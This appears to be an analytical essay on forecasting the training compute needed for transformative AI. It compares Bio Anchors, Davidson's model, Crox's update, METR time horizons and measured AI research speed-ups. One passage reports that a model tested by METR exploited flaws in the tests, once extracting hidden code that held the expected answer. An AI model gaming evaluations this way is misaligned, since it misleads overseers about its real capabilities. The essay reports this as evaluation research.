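Developers now filter web pages with trained classifiers, pay experts to write examples and generate text with other models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares this work on data with progress in model design by combining model recipes and datasets from different years. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from the Reddit-linked pages used for GPT-2 to a carefully filtered scrape of the whole web. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of recipe.

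Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that better data explains most of the progress in AI from 2019 to 2024. The recipes they compared were all Transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. If some design changes help more in larger models, experiments with small models will also underestimate their benefit.

The measured gain from better training data depends on the test used. Selecting educational web pages helps a model answer exam questions, but it may do little to help it predict ordinary internet text, such as forum arguments and shopping pages. The same data could therefore yield an eightfold gain in effective compute when measured by exam scores, but almost none when measured by average loss.

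This is a problem for the upper bound from imitation, which depends on how closely a model matches human writing. If better data made models ten times more efficient at science questions, that alone wouldn't justify reducing the bound tenfold. The same data might help less with the remaining differences between a model's papers and a scientist's, or more if it contained many scientific papers.

### Where the savings came from

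Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress in language models since 2018 into five parts:

- The core learning algorithm has become perhaps ten times more efficient at most, apart from the Transformer itself. That is about 30% a year.
- New techniques let models work with much longer texts. Byrnes thinks they matter a lot but can't put a number on them.
- Engineers make the same operations run faster on particular hardware. These gains have a ceiling, since a chip can't exceed its top speed.
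- Training data has improved, partly because smaller models can learn from larger ones.
- RL and similar methods give models new abilities, which he doesn't count as efficiency.

He checks this against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the saving might break down:

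| Source | Reduction in cost | Does it reduce training FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | Yes |
| Faster use of the hardware | 2.5-fold | No |
| Better data | 8-fold | Yes |

Only the algorithms and the data lower the compute requirement. Together they lower it by a factor of 5 × 8 = 40 over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

These factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, but the hardware used to train nanochat allows a rough check. Training took three hours on eight chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the total was about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Published estimates for GPT-2 are about 70 to 145 times higher, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.8 to 2 each year. That is well below a threefold reduction per year, as expected for such a small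 model if gains grow with scale.

Counting hardware engineering as algorithmic progress can lead a forecaster to count the same gain twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their top speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the chips run at only 40% until engineers bring them back to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times faster, but a forecaster who multiplies the number of chips by 60% of their top speed has already included that gain. Byrnes suspects that this partly explains a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms improve about fourfold a year.

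One reader replied that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a few of the dozens of techniques in recent models such as DeepSeek-V3. A member of the research team answered that the paper covers progress only up to 2023. Another reader thought RL should count as efficiency, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it. That is a fair way to measure a gain, and Epoch AI measured a tenfold saving from reasoning training this way. But the result is for models of one size, and RL may scale differently from imitation.

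### A new training method has its own curve

Suppose that imitation gains one point of capability for each tenfold increase in compute and reaches the target at 10^32.4 FLOP, the corrected upper bound. A laboratory tries three new training methods. With 10^24 FLOP, each performs as well as imitation does with 10^25, so all three seem to need only a tenth as much compute. They differ in how much they gain from more compute.

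Imitation has to gain 8.4 points between 10^24 FLOP and the target. The new methods start one point ahead, so they need only 7.4. If one of them gains 1.25 points per tenfold increase in compute, it reaches the target after 7.4 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 5.9 tenfold increases, at 10^29.9 FLOP.

| Points gained per tenfold increase | Compute needed for the target (FLOP) | Saving compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|
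| 0.9 | 10^32.2 | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 10^31.4 | 10-fold |
| 1.25 | 10^29.9 | 300-fold |

A forecaster who applied the tenfold saving from the first test to the target would be right only about the method in the middle row. For the steepest method, one physical FLOP is equivalent to 10 FLOP of imitation in a run of 10^24 FLOP, 56 in a run of 10^27 and 300 at the target. That method does worse than imitation in runs below 10^20 FLOP, so a laboratory that tests new ideas only on small models might reject it.

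Switching away from imitation therefore doesn't add a fixed number of effective FLOP. RL could be like the method in the top row, since Ord found that gains from RL need much larger increases in compute than gains from pre-training. It could also be like the method in the bottom row if better techniques make its curve steeper, as Epoch AI notes that some improvements in Khatri and colleagues' experiments do. No existing measurement shows how steep RL's curve would be at 10^29 FLOP on scientific work.

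A better training method can't always be expressed as a compute multiplier. If imitating human Go players levels off at about their strength, no amount of imitation compute would match AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play. RL could also level off below the capability required, however much compute it saves at first. A forecaster who expects a change of method needs a separate estimate for the new method, which may improve with compute at a different rate and level off at a different point.

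### How the growth assumptions fared

Forecasts also depend on how fast effective compute grows. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2023 report. Based on later estimates from Epoch AI, it grew about 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold and algorithms improved threefold.

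Their estimates of spending and the price of computing were fairly close, though they left out the trend towards longer training runs. Their largest error was expecting algorithms to improve by only 30% a year. This error accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's result for AlexNet, which implies about 70% a year, and then lowered the figure. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on image recognition, while nobody could yet test an algorithm on a transformative task. Such a task might also need progress on several separate problems at once. She wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and that others might reasonably raise the figure. Alexander thinks AlexNet was a poor guide because matching it was an easy task with few improvements left to find. He cites later research that found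 a tenfold difference in the speed of progress between easy and hard tasks.

Over five years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 600, and growth of 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by 140,000. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 2020 training run. The slower rate would close that gap in almost 20 years, by about 2040, and the faster one in less than 11, by about 2031. John Crox, who made the comparison that Alexander uses, put the measured rates into Davidson's model, which moved its AGI date from 2043 to 2030.

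However, the 10.7-fold rate may not hold for another decade. If part of the threefold improvement in algorithms came from using Transformers at larger scales, that part will shrink when compute grows more slowly. On the LSTM and Transformer lines above, apparent progress falls from 64% a year to 31% if compute only doubles each year, and to zero if compute stops growing.

Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason. If so, algorithms and data could continue to lower the compute requirement even while training runs stay about the same size. But nobody has measured how much of that reduction would carry over to a run a thousand times larger.

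## Estimates that start from what today's AI can do

A forecaster can start from an existing AI rather than from a brain or a perfect imitation of scientists. The forecaster places the AI on a scale of capability, estimates how far it is from the top, and converts that distance into effective compute. Because the AI already exists, the estimate automatically accounts for whatever mixture of imitation, RL and generated data its developer used.

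The estimate depends heavily on how capability is measured. The systems of 2026 seem to be about two to four orders of magnitude short of full automation, judged by how much they speed up AI research. They seem to be five to eight and a half orders of magnitude short of doing year-long projects, judged by the length of the tasks they finish reliably.

### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Tom Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, measures capability by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI could readily do. He calls the increase in effective compute needed to go from 20% of tasks to all of them the effective FLOP gap. Davidson starts at 20% because one success, such as self-driving cars, could alone account for 5%. AI that could automate 20% of the work might add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion.

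His guess of four orders of magnitude for the gap rests on several weak pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3 took 300 times as much compute, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
| Brain size | A tenfold larger brain might add 120 IQ points, and a tenfold larger model takes about 100 times as much compute to train | About 2 |
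| Cotra's horizons | The easier tasks might need feedback every 10 seconds and the hardest only every month | More than 5 |
| Reorganising work | Using AI for part of a job may be almost as hard as using it for the whole job | Smaller than otherwise |
| Limits of existing systems | 10^27 effective FLOP would not be enough for 20% of tasks, and all of them need 10^36 | Less than 9 |

The 120 IQ points come from data in which a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more points. It takes 24 such increases to make a brain ten times larger. Davidson admits this is a heroic extrapolation, and it probably underestimates the gap. An AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it may automate many tasks long before it can do the rest.

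The model also needs a compute figure for every other share of tasks. With Davidson's central values, automation in the model's code begins at 10^30 effective FLOP and reaches 5% at 10^30.6, 20% at 10^32, 50% at 10^33.7 and 100% at 10^36. Going from 1% to 20% therefore takes about two orders of magnitude. Davidson chose this lower part of the curve partly for convenience. He expects that gap to be at least roughly as large as the one from 20% to 100%, which is four orders of magnitude.

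One critic found that the code also can lower the compute requirement for the easiest tasks when a forecaster raises it for the hardest. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a lot of RL on long projects, and raises the requirement for 100% of tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 without changing the requirement for 20%. The code then lowers the requirement for 5% from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, even though nothing about the easy tasks has changed. As a result, AI in the model can do those tasks with 12 times less compute, and investors notice its potential about two and a half years sooner.

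Davidson built the model mainly to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. A simple version in which only human investment drives progress gives about eight years. The full model, in which AI speeds up research as it takes over more tasks, gives about five years with his best-guess inputs and a median of about three years across many simulations.

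### Moving the curve to fit the systems of 2024

Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP came from Cotra's anchors, not from any existing system. In 2025 Crox kept the approximate shape of Davidson's curve but fixed its lower end to the AI of late 2024. He put the best systems at about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms, and guessed that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. That left about 5.3 orders of magnitude:

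10^27 × 10^5.3 ≈ 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP

The new requirement is almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's. Part of the difference may be a change of units, since Davidson's figure of 10^36 is for 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, two more years of progress would account for about one of the four orders of magnitude.

The table shows how the requirement changes with the share of tasks that a system of 10^27 effective FLOP can automate. The middle column uses Davidson's curve. The right-hand column assumes that every tenfold increase in the share takes three more orders of magnitude of effective FLOP, so going from 1% to 100% still takes six.

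| Share automatable with 10^27 effective FLOP | Requirement on Davidson's curve | Requirement on the smoother curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10^33.0 | 10^36.0 |
| 1% | 10^32.9 | 10^33.0 |
| 2.5% | 10^32.7 | 10^31.8 |
| 10% | 10^31.9 | 10^30.0 |

(Crox's own figure of 10^32.3 is slightly below the one in the middle column because he starts the curve at 1.25% instead of zero.)

Whether the automated share is 0.1% or 2.5% makes almost no difference on Davidson's curve, because the curve rises from zero to 5% with less than a fourfold increase in compute. The compute requirement falls because Crox judges that AI could already automate some research in 2024. On the original curve, automation doesn't begin until 10^30 effective FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the systems Crox started from.

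On the smoother curve, the estimate depends heavily on the share. Crox thinks the true relationship is probably smoother than Davidson's, so a bad guess about the share could make his estimate badly wrong. With a share of 0.1%, which he considers implausible, the smoother curve gives the same 10^36 as Davidson's.

The estimate also depends on the distance to the top. Crox's conservative scenario combines a share of 1% with a total distance of eight orders of magnitude instead of six, which gives 10^35. His aggressive scenario combines a share of 10% with a total distance of four and a half orders of magnitude, which gives about 4 × 10^30 if the whole of Davidson's curve shrinks in proportion.

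### Where the 2.5% came from

Crox acknowledged that the share is hard to base on data. He cited tests in which AI systems matched human researchers given about four hours for a research engineering problem, and earlier tests in which AI systems did about as well as a good researcher working for half an hour. He also cited interviews in which AI researchers expected software engineering to be automated first.

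These results don't measure the share of a researcher's work, weighted by its value, that a company could profitably hand to an AI. The test problems came with clear instructions and a score. In a real project, someone has to decide which problem to work on, and a single failed task can hold up everything else. An AI could match people on most four-hour test problems whether it can automate 0.5% of the work or 10%.

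As a check on a share of 1%, Crox suggested that AI researchers who earn $500,000 a year might pay $500 a month for AI tools. That is $6,000 a year, or 1.2% of their pay, which fits 1% but not 2.5% (about $1,000 a month). But the amount they would pay reflects how much the tools help, which isn't the same as how many tasks the tools can automate. A search engine may be worth thousands of dollars a year to a researcher without automating any research.

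He then used a share of AI research to calculate the requirement for automating the whole economy. Davidson's model assumes that research is easier to automate, so when AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already do 40% of those in research. If the same ratio applied in 2024, Crox's 2.5% of research tasks would correspond to 1.25% of tasks in the economy. Using the lower figure hardly changes the requirement on Davidson's curve but raises it eightfold on the smoother one.

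The starting compute is uncertain too. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1-405B to calculate its training compute, but Crox had to infer the size of OpenAI's o1 from the price of using it. A tenfold error in the starting compute would change the requirement tenfold.

A larger problem is that current systems provide no evidence about how much compute the hardest tasks need. If those tasks needed 1,000 times more than Davidson thought, Crox's requirement would be 2 × 10^35, but every measurement of 2024's AI would be the same.

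### Measuring the distance in working time

Task length is easier to measure than the share of work AI could do. METR times people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks, gives GPT-4 a 50% horizon of 4 minutes.

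To connect horizons to compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models that share the same algorithms but differ in size. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, which gave them 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. On logarithmic axes, the points lie close to parallel straight lines:

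horizon = constant × (effective FLOP)^0.454

Ten times more effective compute therefore makes the horizon 2.8 times longer, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times more compute.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism that would produce such a relationship. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the model has the same small probability of failing each one, and a single failure ruins the task. A model that fails 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 in a row, and one that fails 0.1% has the same chance of completing 693. The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so if the error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute.

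The compute needed rises much more slowly with task length than with the length of imitation. Under the corrected scaling law, a model needs 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute to write undetected for ten times as long. Doing tasks ten times as long takes 2.2 orders of magnitude more. This supports Larsen's view that competence takes less compute than perfect imitation, though the two results come from different models and neither shows how long the text or the task has to be.

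The evidence for the exponent is thin. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from the models' scores on other tests. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope for all the models accounts for 91% of the variation that remains after allowing for differences between families and tests. The largest models fall below the line, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this raises the figure to 95%, and fitting a curve that flattens as compute grows raises it to 97%. If the flattening is real, long tasks need more compute than the straight line implies.

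### How long a task an automated coder must handle

To turn horizons into a compute requirement, a forecaster has to choose the horizon that counts as success. The AI Futures Project uses a milestone it calls the automated coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Its model relates effective compute to METR's horizons and treats the horizon such an AI would need as an uncertain input. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher published a simplified version of this model, whose endpoint is near-full automation of AI research.

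There is no agreed way to choose the threshold. Programmers rarely work alone on one task for a year, which suggests that an AI able to do month-long tasks could replace them if someone divided up the work. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work and have clear measures of success. An AI might need a time horizon of years on such tasks before it could handle a month of real work with unclear instructions and changing plans.

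With an exponent of 0.454, each tenfold increase in the horizon threshold adds 2.2 orders of magnitude to the compute requirement. Requiring a ten-year horizon instead of a one-month horizon (a factor of 120) adds 4.6 orders of magnitude for the same milestone.

The AI Futures Project's model also allows for each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so the longer project may require few new skills. Suppose the first doubling takes the usual 0.66 orders of magnitude and each later one takes 10% less than the one before. Even an unlimited number of doublings would then take only 6.6 orders of magnitude. The flattening that Whitfill and colleagues found suggests that doublings get harder instead, but their models were far too weak to show what happens at horizons of months or years.

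### What the systems of 2026 can do

Researchers can no longer place the best systems precisely on METR's scale. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so they can't distinguish a model that can work for a week from one that can work for a month. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

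Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts. With the exponent above, a threefold difference in the horizon corresponds to a tenfold difference in effective compute.

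Companies' own data give much shorter horizons than the tests do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their researchers' everyday use of AI. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. For OpenAI, Naam gets 16 minutes after allowing for faulty tools and for requests that were unclear or impossible. A projection from test scores gives about nine hours, 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

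The table shows the distance from each starting point to three possible thresholds. It assumes that the exponent, which Whitfill and colleagues measured for 50% horizons, also applies at 80%.

| Threshold, in working time | Distance from 9 hours (orders of magnitude) | Distance from 16 minutes (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| One year | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| Ten years | 7.4 | 10.7 |

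The right-hand column probably exaggerates the distance. METR's times are for skilled programmers new to the task, and an expert who knows the subject may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's 16 minutes are an expert's time, they could correspond to as much as 160 minutes on METR's scale. From 160 minutes, the distance to one year on that scale would be 6.3 orders of magnitude instead of 8.5. The nine-hour starting point may also be wrong, because it was estimated from scores on Epoch AI's capability index using a rule of thumb, not measured directly.

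If each doubling takes 10% less than the last, going from nine hours to the one-year threshold takes only 3.7 orders of magnitude of compute. The assumption about later doublings therefore affects the estimate about as much as the disputed starting point does.

### What a twofold speed-up implies

AI's effect on research gives a more optimistic estimate. In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI had accelerated work at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

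Davidson's model can convert this into a share of tasks. If AI takes over a fraction x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the work done by at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). Running many more AIs than there were people increases it further, but the remaining human tasks hold everything up. With Davidson's best guess for this bottleneck, the most the AIs can achieve is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3

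A twofold speed-up then implies that AI does between 21% and 50% of research tasks. On Davidson's curve, these shares are about 4 and 2.3 orders of magnitude below full automation. If Anthropic's best system took about as much compute as the outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the requirement with 2026 algorithms is:

10^27 × 10^2.3 ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP, if AI does 50% of the tasks

10^27 × 10^4 = 10^31 FLOP, if AI does 21%

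METR's full interval for the speed-up widens the range to between 10^28.5 and 10^32 FLOP.

This calculation replaces Crox's guess about the share with a measured effect, but the measurement is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration is also clearest when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If AI contributed less, its share of tasks is smaller and the remaining distance is larger.

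AI research may also be a poor guide to other work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. This shows that strong results in programming don't yet extend to the hardest problems in other fields. Because the test is deliberately difficult, the score doesn't measure the share of work AI can do in those fields.

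The short horizons at OpenAI and Google are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because a horizon measures only what the AI can finish without help. An AI that reliably finishes only 16-minute tasks can still do much of the work if researchers divide their projects into small pieces and check the results. Davidson's definition counts those tasks as automatable if a company could profitably reorganise the work this way within a year. Full automation requires AI to do the dividing and checking too, so the speed-up may make it look closer than it is.

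### When the training method changes midway

Starting from current systems avoids some of the problems with effective compute. The range of 2 × 10^29 to 10^31 FLOP assumes 2026 algorithms, so it doesn't depend on how much algorithms have improved since 2020. RL and longer reasoning are already part of the starting point, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate how much each contributed. But the forecaster still needs to know how much capability each further tenfold increase in compute will add, and the available measurements come from older methods.

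Until 2024, the figures agreed well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.454, that requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. If physical compute grew four- or fivefold a year, algorithms had to improve about threefold a year, in line with other estimates. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold from their own version of this calculation, with an interval from 2 to 37.

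Then horizons began to grow faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which is eightfold growth a year. If horizons still scaled with effective compute at the old exponent, this would take about 100-fold growth in effective compute a year. Even if physical compute had kept growing fivefold a year, algorithms would have had to improve about 20-fold a year.

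RL probably explains much of the change, but it may have either given horizons a one-off boost or made them grow faster with compute. If a new generation of models has ten times the compute of the last, its horizon will be 2.8 times longer at the old exponent. If RL also multiplies the horizon by four, the total increase is 11-fold, and a forecaster comparing the two generations will calculate an exponent of about 1.06. Getting from nine hours to a year then seems to take 2.2 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 5.2.

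This forecast is too low by a factor of about a thousand if the boost was a one-off, but about right if RL made the slope steeper, in which case the old exponent is wrong. To find out, researchers would have to train several models with the same RL method and different amounts of compute, then measure their horizons on long tasks. Whitfill and colleagues' model families can't be used to answer the question because Meta and Alibaba released them in 2024, before developers used RL on a large scale.

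One analyst who studied METR's data in early 2026 expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a large part of training compute and developers could no longer increase it so cheaply. METR's November update shows no such slowdown on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America. The results were worse on tasks that require judgement. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

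This difference matters because RL works best where a computer can check the answer, and most of METR's earlier tasks were of that kind. A new training method can therefore move a system up the scale much more than it brings the system closer to full automation. Naam reports that the horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from the tests implied. The data cover only a few months at one company, but the tasks are ones its researchers wanted done.

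## How the distribution moves when the assumptions change

The chance that the largest training run in 2030 will meet the compute requirement is about 21% if the requirement centres on 10^35 FLOP, 55% if it centres on 10^32, and 83% if it centres on 10^29. The compute forecast is the same in all three cases, so the chances differ only because of the assumed requirement, which depends mostly on how developers train the AI.

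### The estimates side by side

The table converts each estimate to 2023 effective FLOP, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year. An estimate for 2020 algorithms therefore falls by a factor of 27, and one for 2026 algorithms rises by the same factor.

| Estimate | Algorithms of | What the AI must do | Assumed training | Median as given (FLOP) | Median in 2023 effective FLOP | Spread as given |
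|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 2020 | Transform the world | Feedback after anything from a second to years | About 10^34.5 | 10^33 | Anchors from 10^28 to 10^41 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2020 | All cognitive tasks | As in Bio Anchors | 10^36 | 10^34.6 | About as wide as Bio Anchors |
| Direct Approach, as published | 2023 | Write papers an expert can't tell from a scientist's | Imitation | 10^35 | 10^35 | Standard deviation of 7 orders of magnitude |
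| Direct Approach, corrected | 2023 | The same | Imitation | 10^32.4 | 10^32.4 | Standard deviation of 6 |
| Barnett's own view | 2023 | Raise world output or energy use to 130% of its peak | Something cheaper than perfect imitation | 10^32 | 10^32 | Standard deviation of 3 |
| Larsen | Not stated | Transform the world | Something better than imitation | 10^29 | 10^29, if he meant 2023 algorithms | None given |
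| Crox | 2022 | All tasks | As for the systems of 2024 | 10^32.3 | 10^31.8 | 10^30.6 to 10^35 |
| Speed-up of AI research | 2026 | All tasks | Imitation, then RL | 10^29.3 to 10^31 | 10^30.7 to 10^32.4 | 10^28.5 to 10^32 |

Byrnes's 10^23 FLOP for a brain-like learner is missing because it applies to whatever year someone discovers the algorithm.

Five of the eight rows are between 10^30.7 and 10^33 in 2023 terms, but they are not independent estimates. Open Philanthropy started from Bio Anchors. Crox and the speed-up estimate reused Open Philanthropy's curve, and Barnett started from the Direct Approach. Most of the table therefore goes back to two sources, the size of the brain and the Chinchilla scaling law.

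The order of the rows also depends on the conversion. The speed-up estimate is lower than Bio Anchors in the table, but it would be higher if algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold. Bio Anchors would then fall to 10^31.5, and the speed-up estimate would rise to between 10^32.3 and 10^34.

### Lowering an upper bound

The Direct Approach gives an upper bound, and a forecast needs a central estimate. In July 2023 Epoch AI changed its forecasting model to allow for this. It now shrinks the distance between each exponent and 25 to five sevenths of what it was:

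new exponent = 25 + 5/7 × (old exponent − 25)

A bound of 10^35 FLOP becomes about 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP. The fixed point, 10^25 FLOP, was roughly the size of the largest training run at the time.

Epoch AI gives no derivation of 5/7. It thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if next-token prediction remains the dominant approach. At 10^35, rescaling by 5/7 removes 2.9 orders of magnitude, which is consistent with that view, but so are 4/7 and 6/7, which give 10^30.7 and 10^33.6 respectively.

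The rescaling also lowers high bounds by more than low ones.

| Upper bound (FLOP) | After rescaling (FLOP) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^28.6 | 27-fold |
| 10^35 | 10^32.1 | 720-fold |
| 10^40 | 10^35.7 | 19,000-fold |

This pattern would be right if capability rose faster with compute under the better training method than under imitation. Suppose the two methods perform equally well at 10^25 FLOP, and the new one gains 1.4 times as much capability from each further tenfold increase in compute. It then needs five sevenths as many tenfold increases to reach any target, which is exactly the published rescaling. Nobody has measured such a difference. If the better method instead reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, the right adjustment would be to subtract a constant from every exponent. Subtracting 3 also moves 10^35 to 10^32, but it leaves the spread at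 seven orders of magnitude, while the rescaling narrows it to five.

The choice between rescaling the bound and subtracting three orders of magnitude matters more now that Besiroglu and colleagues have corrected the scaling law. With the corrected bound of 10^32.4, rescaling gives 10^30.3 and subtracting gives 10^29.4.

### Updating on what hasn't happened

Any wide distribution puts some probability on amounts of compute that developers have already used. The simplest fix is to delete everything below the largest training run so far and scale up the rest until it adds to 100%. Barnett and Besiroglu object that this makes the probability jump from zero to a substantial value at the cut-off. If a run of 10^25 FLOP produced nothing close to transformative AI, most people would also become more doubtful that 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough.

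They therefore use a smoother method, which treats the requirement as a scale rather than a sharp threshold. If the requirement is R and developers are training with C FLOP, transformative AI arrives at a rate of:

arrivals per year = (C ÷ R)^0.3

When C = R, the arrival rate is one per year, which gives a 63% chance of arrival within a year. With a thousandth of that compute, the chance is still 12%. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 0.3 only to set how smooth the update is. A higher exponent would bring the result closer to a simple cut-off.

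The next step is to calculate, for each value of R, the probability that no transformative AI would have arrived by now. Epoch AI's model represents the history as eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. The probability of no arrival over that period is 0.2% if R is 10^23, 22% if it is 10^25, 82% if it is 10^28 and 99% if it is 10^32. Multiplying the original probabilities by these figures and scaling up the results almost eliminates 10^23, makes 10^28 slightly less likely and hardly affects 10^32.

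Both methods need a judgement about whether transformative AI has arrived, which can be made sooner from tests of what models can do than from economic statistics. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that in November 2026 the institute tried six models on its own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it sets for employees. That is evidence against the lowest estimates of the compute required, although another developer might have got more from the same compute.

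### A worked example

This example assumes that the exponent of the compute requirement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The curve is centred on 35 for the published bound on imitation, 32 for Barnett's own view and 29 for Larsen's.

For the compute already spent, it uses Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. For 2030 it uses 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size of run that Epoch AI judged feasible in a 2024 analysis. Algorithms improve threefold a year from 2023:

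already spent: 5 × 10^26 × 3^2 = 4.5 × 10^27 ≈ 10^27.65 effective FLOP

available in 2030: 2 × 10^29 × 3^7 ≈ 4.4 × 10^32 ≈ 10^32.64 effective FLOP

With the centre at 32, the bell curve has 58.5% of its area below 32.64 and 7.4% below 27.65. Cutting off the part below 27.65 leaves:

(58.5 − 7.4) ÷ (100 − 7.4) ≈ 55%

The same steps give 21% for a centre of 35 and 83% for a centre of 29. The table shows the same calculation with faster algorithmic progress and with a wider spread.

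| Assumptions | Centre 10^35 | Centre 10^32 | Centre 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold yearly progress, standard deviation 3 | 21% | 55% | 83% |
| Tenfold yearly progress, standard deviation 3 | 66% | 91% | 99% |
| Threefold yearly progress, standard deviation 5 | 27% | 44% | 62% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, effective compute in 2030 is another 4,600 times larger. The cut-off also rises, because Grok 4's training run then counts as 5 × 10^28 effective FLOP, but this has a much smaller effect.

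The 99% is probably too high, because the forecaster may have counted one improvement twice. They might choose a centre of 10^29 because RL needs less compute than imitation, and tenfold progress because models improved quickly after developers adopted RL. The switch to RL would then have both lowered the requirement and raised the effective compute.

Widening the spread can move a forecast in either direction, and it makes forecasts with different centres more alike. With a wider spread, a forecast centred on 10^35 includes a greater chance that the requirement is much lower, whereas one centred on 10^29 includes a greater chance that it is very high. The cut-off also removes more of the low values from the forecast centred on 10^29.

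Without a cut-off, the chances would be 22%, 58% and 89%, so taking into account that transformative AI has not yet appeared lowers the forecast by one to six percentage points. The smoother method, applied to a single year of runs at 4.5 × 10^27, gives about 19%, 51% and 80%. Replacing Grok 4 with the outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra raises the cut-off to 2.7 × 10^28 and gives almost the same results, though Astra is too new for anyone to know its full effects.

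The adjustments to the upper bound matter much more. The published Direct Approach, with its original spread of seven orders of magnitude, gives a 26% chance by 2030. Correcting the scaling law raises this to 38%. Rescaling the corrected distribution by 5/7 raises it to 60%, the largest increase, although this step has the least evidence behind it.

### Combining several estimates

A forecaster who finds several estimates plausible can weight their distributions and add them together, as Cotra did with her anchors. The result is wider than a single curve placed at the average of the centres, because it includes the disagreement between the estimates. For example, an equal mixture of three bell curves centred on 35, 32 and 29, each with a standard deviation of 3, has a standard deviation of 3.9, compared with 3 for a single curve centred on their average of 32.

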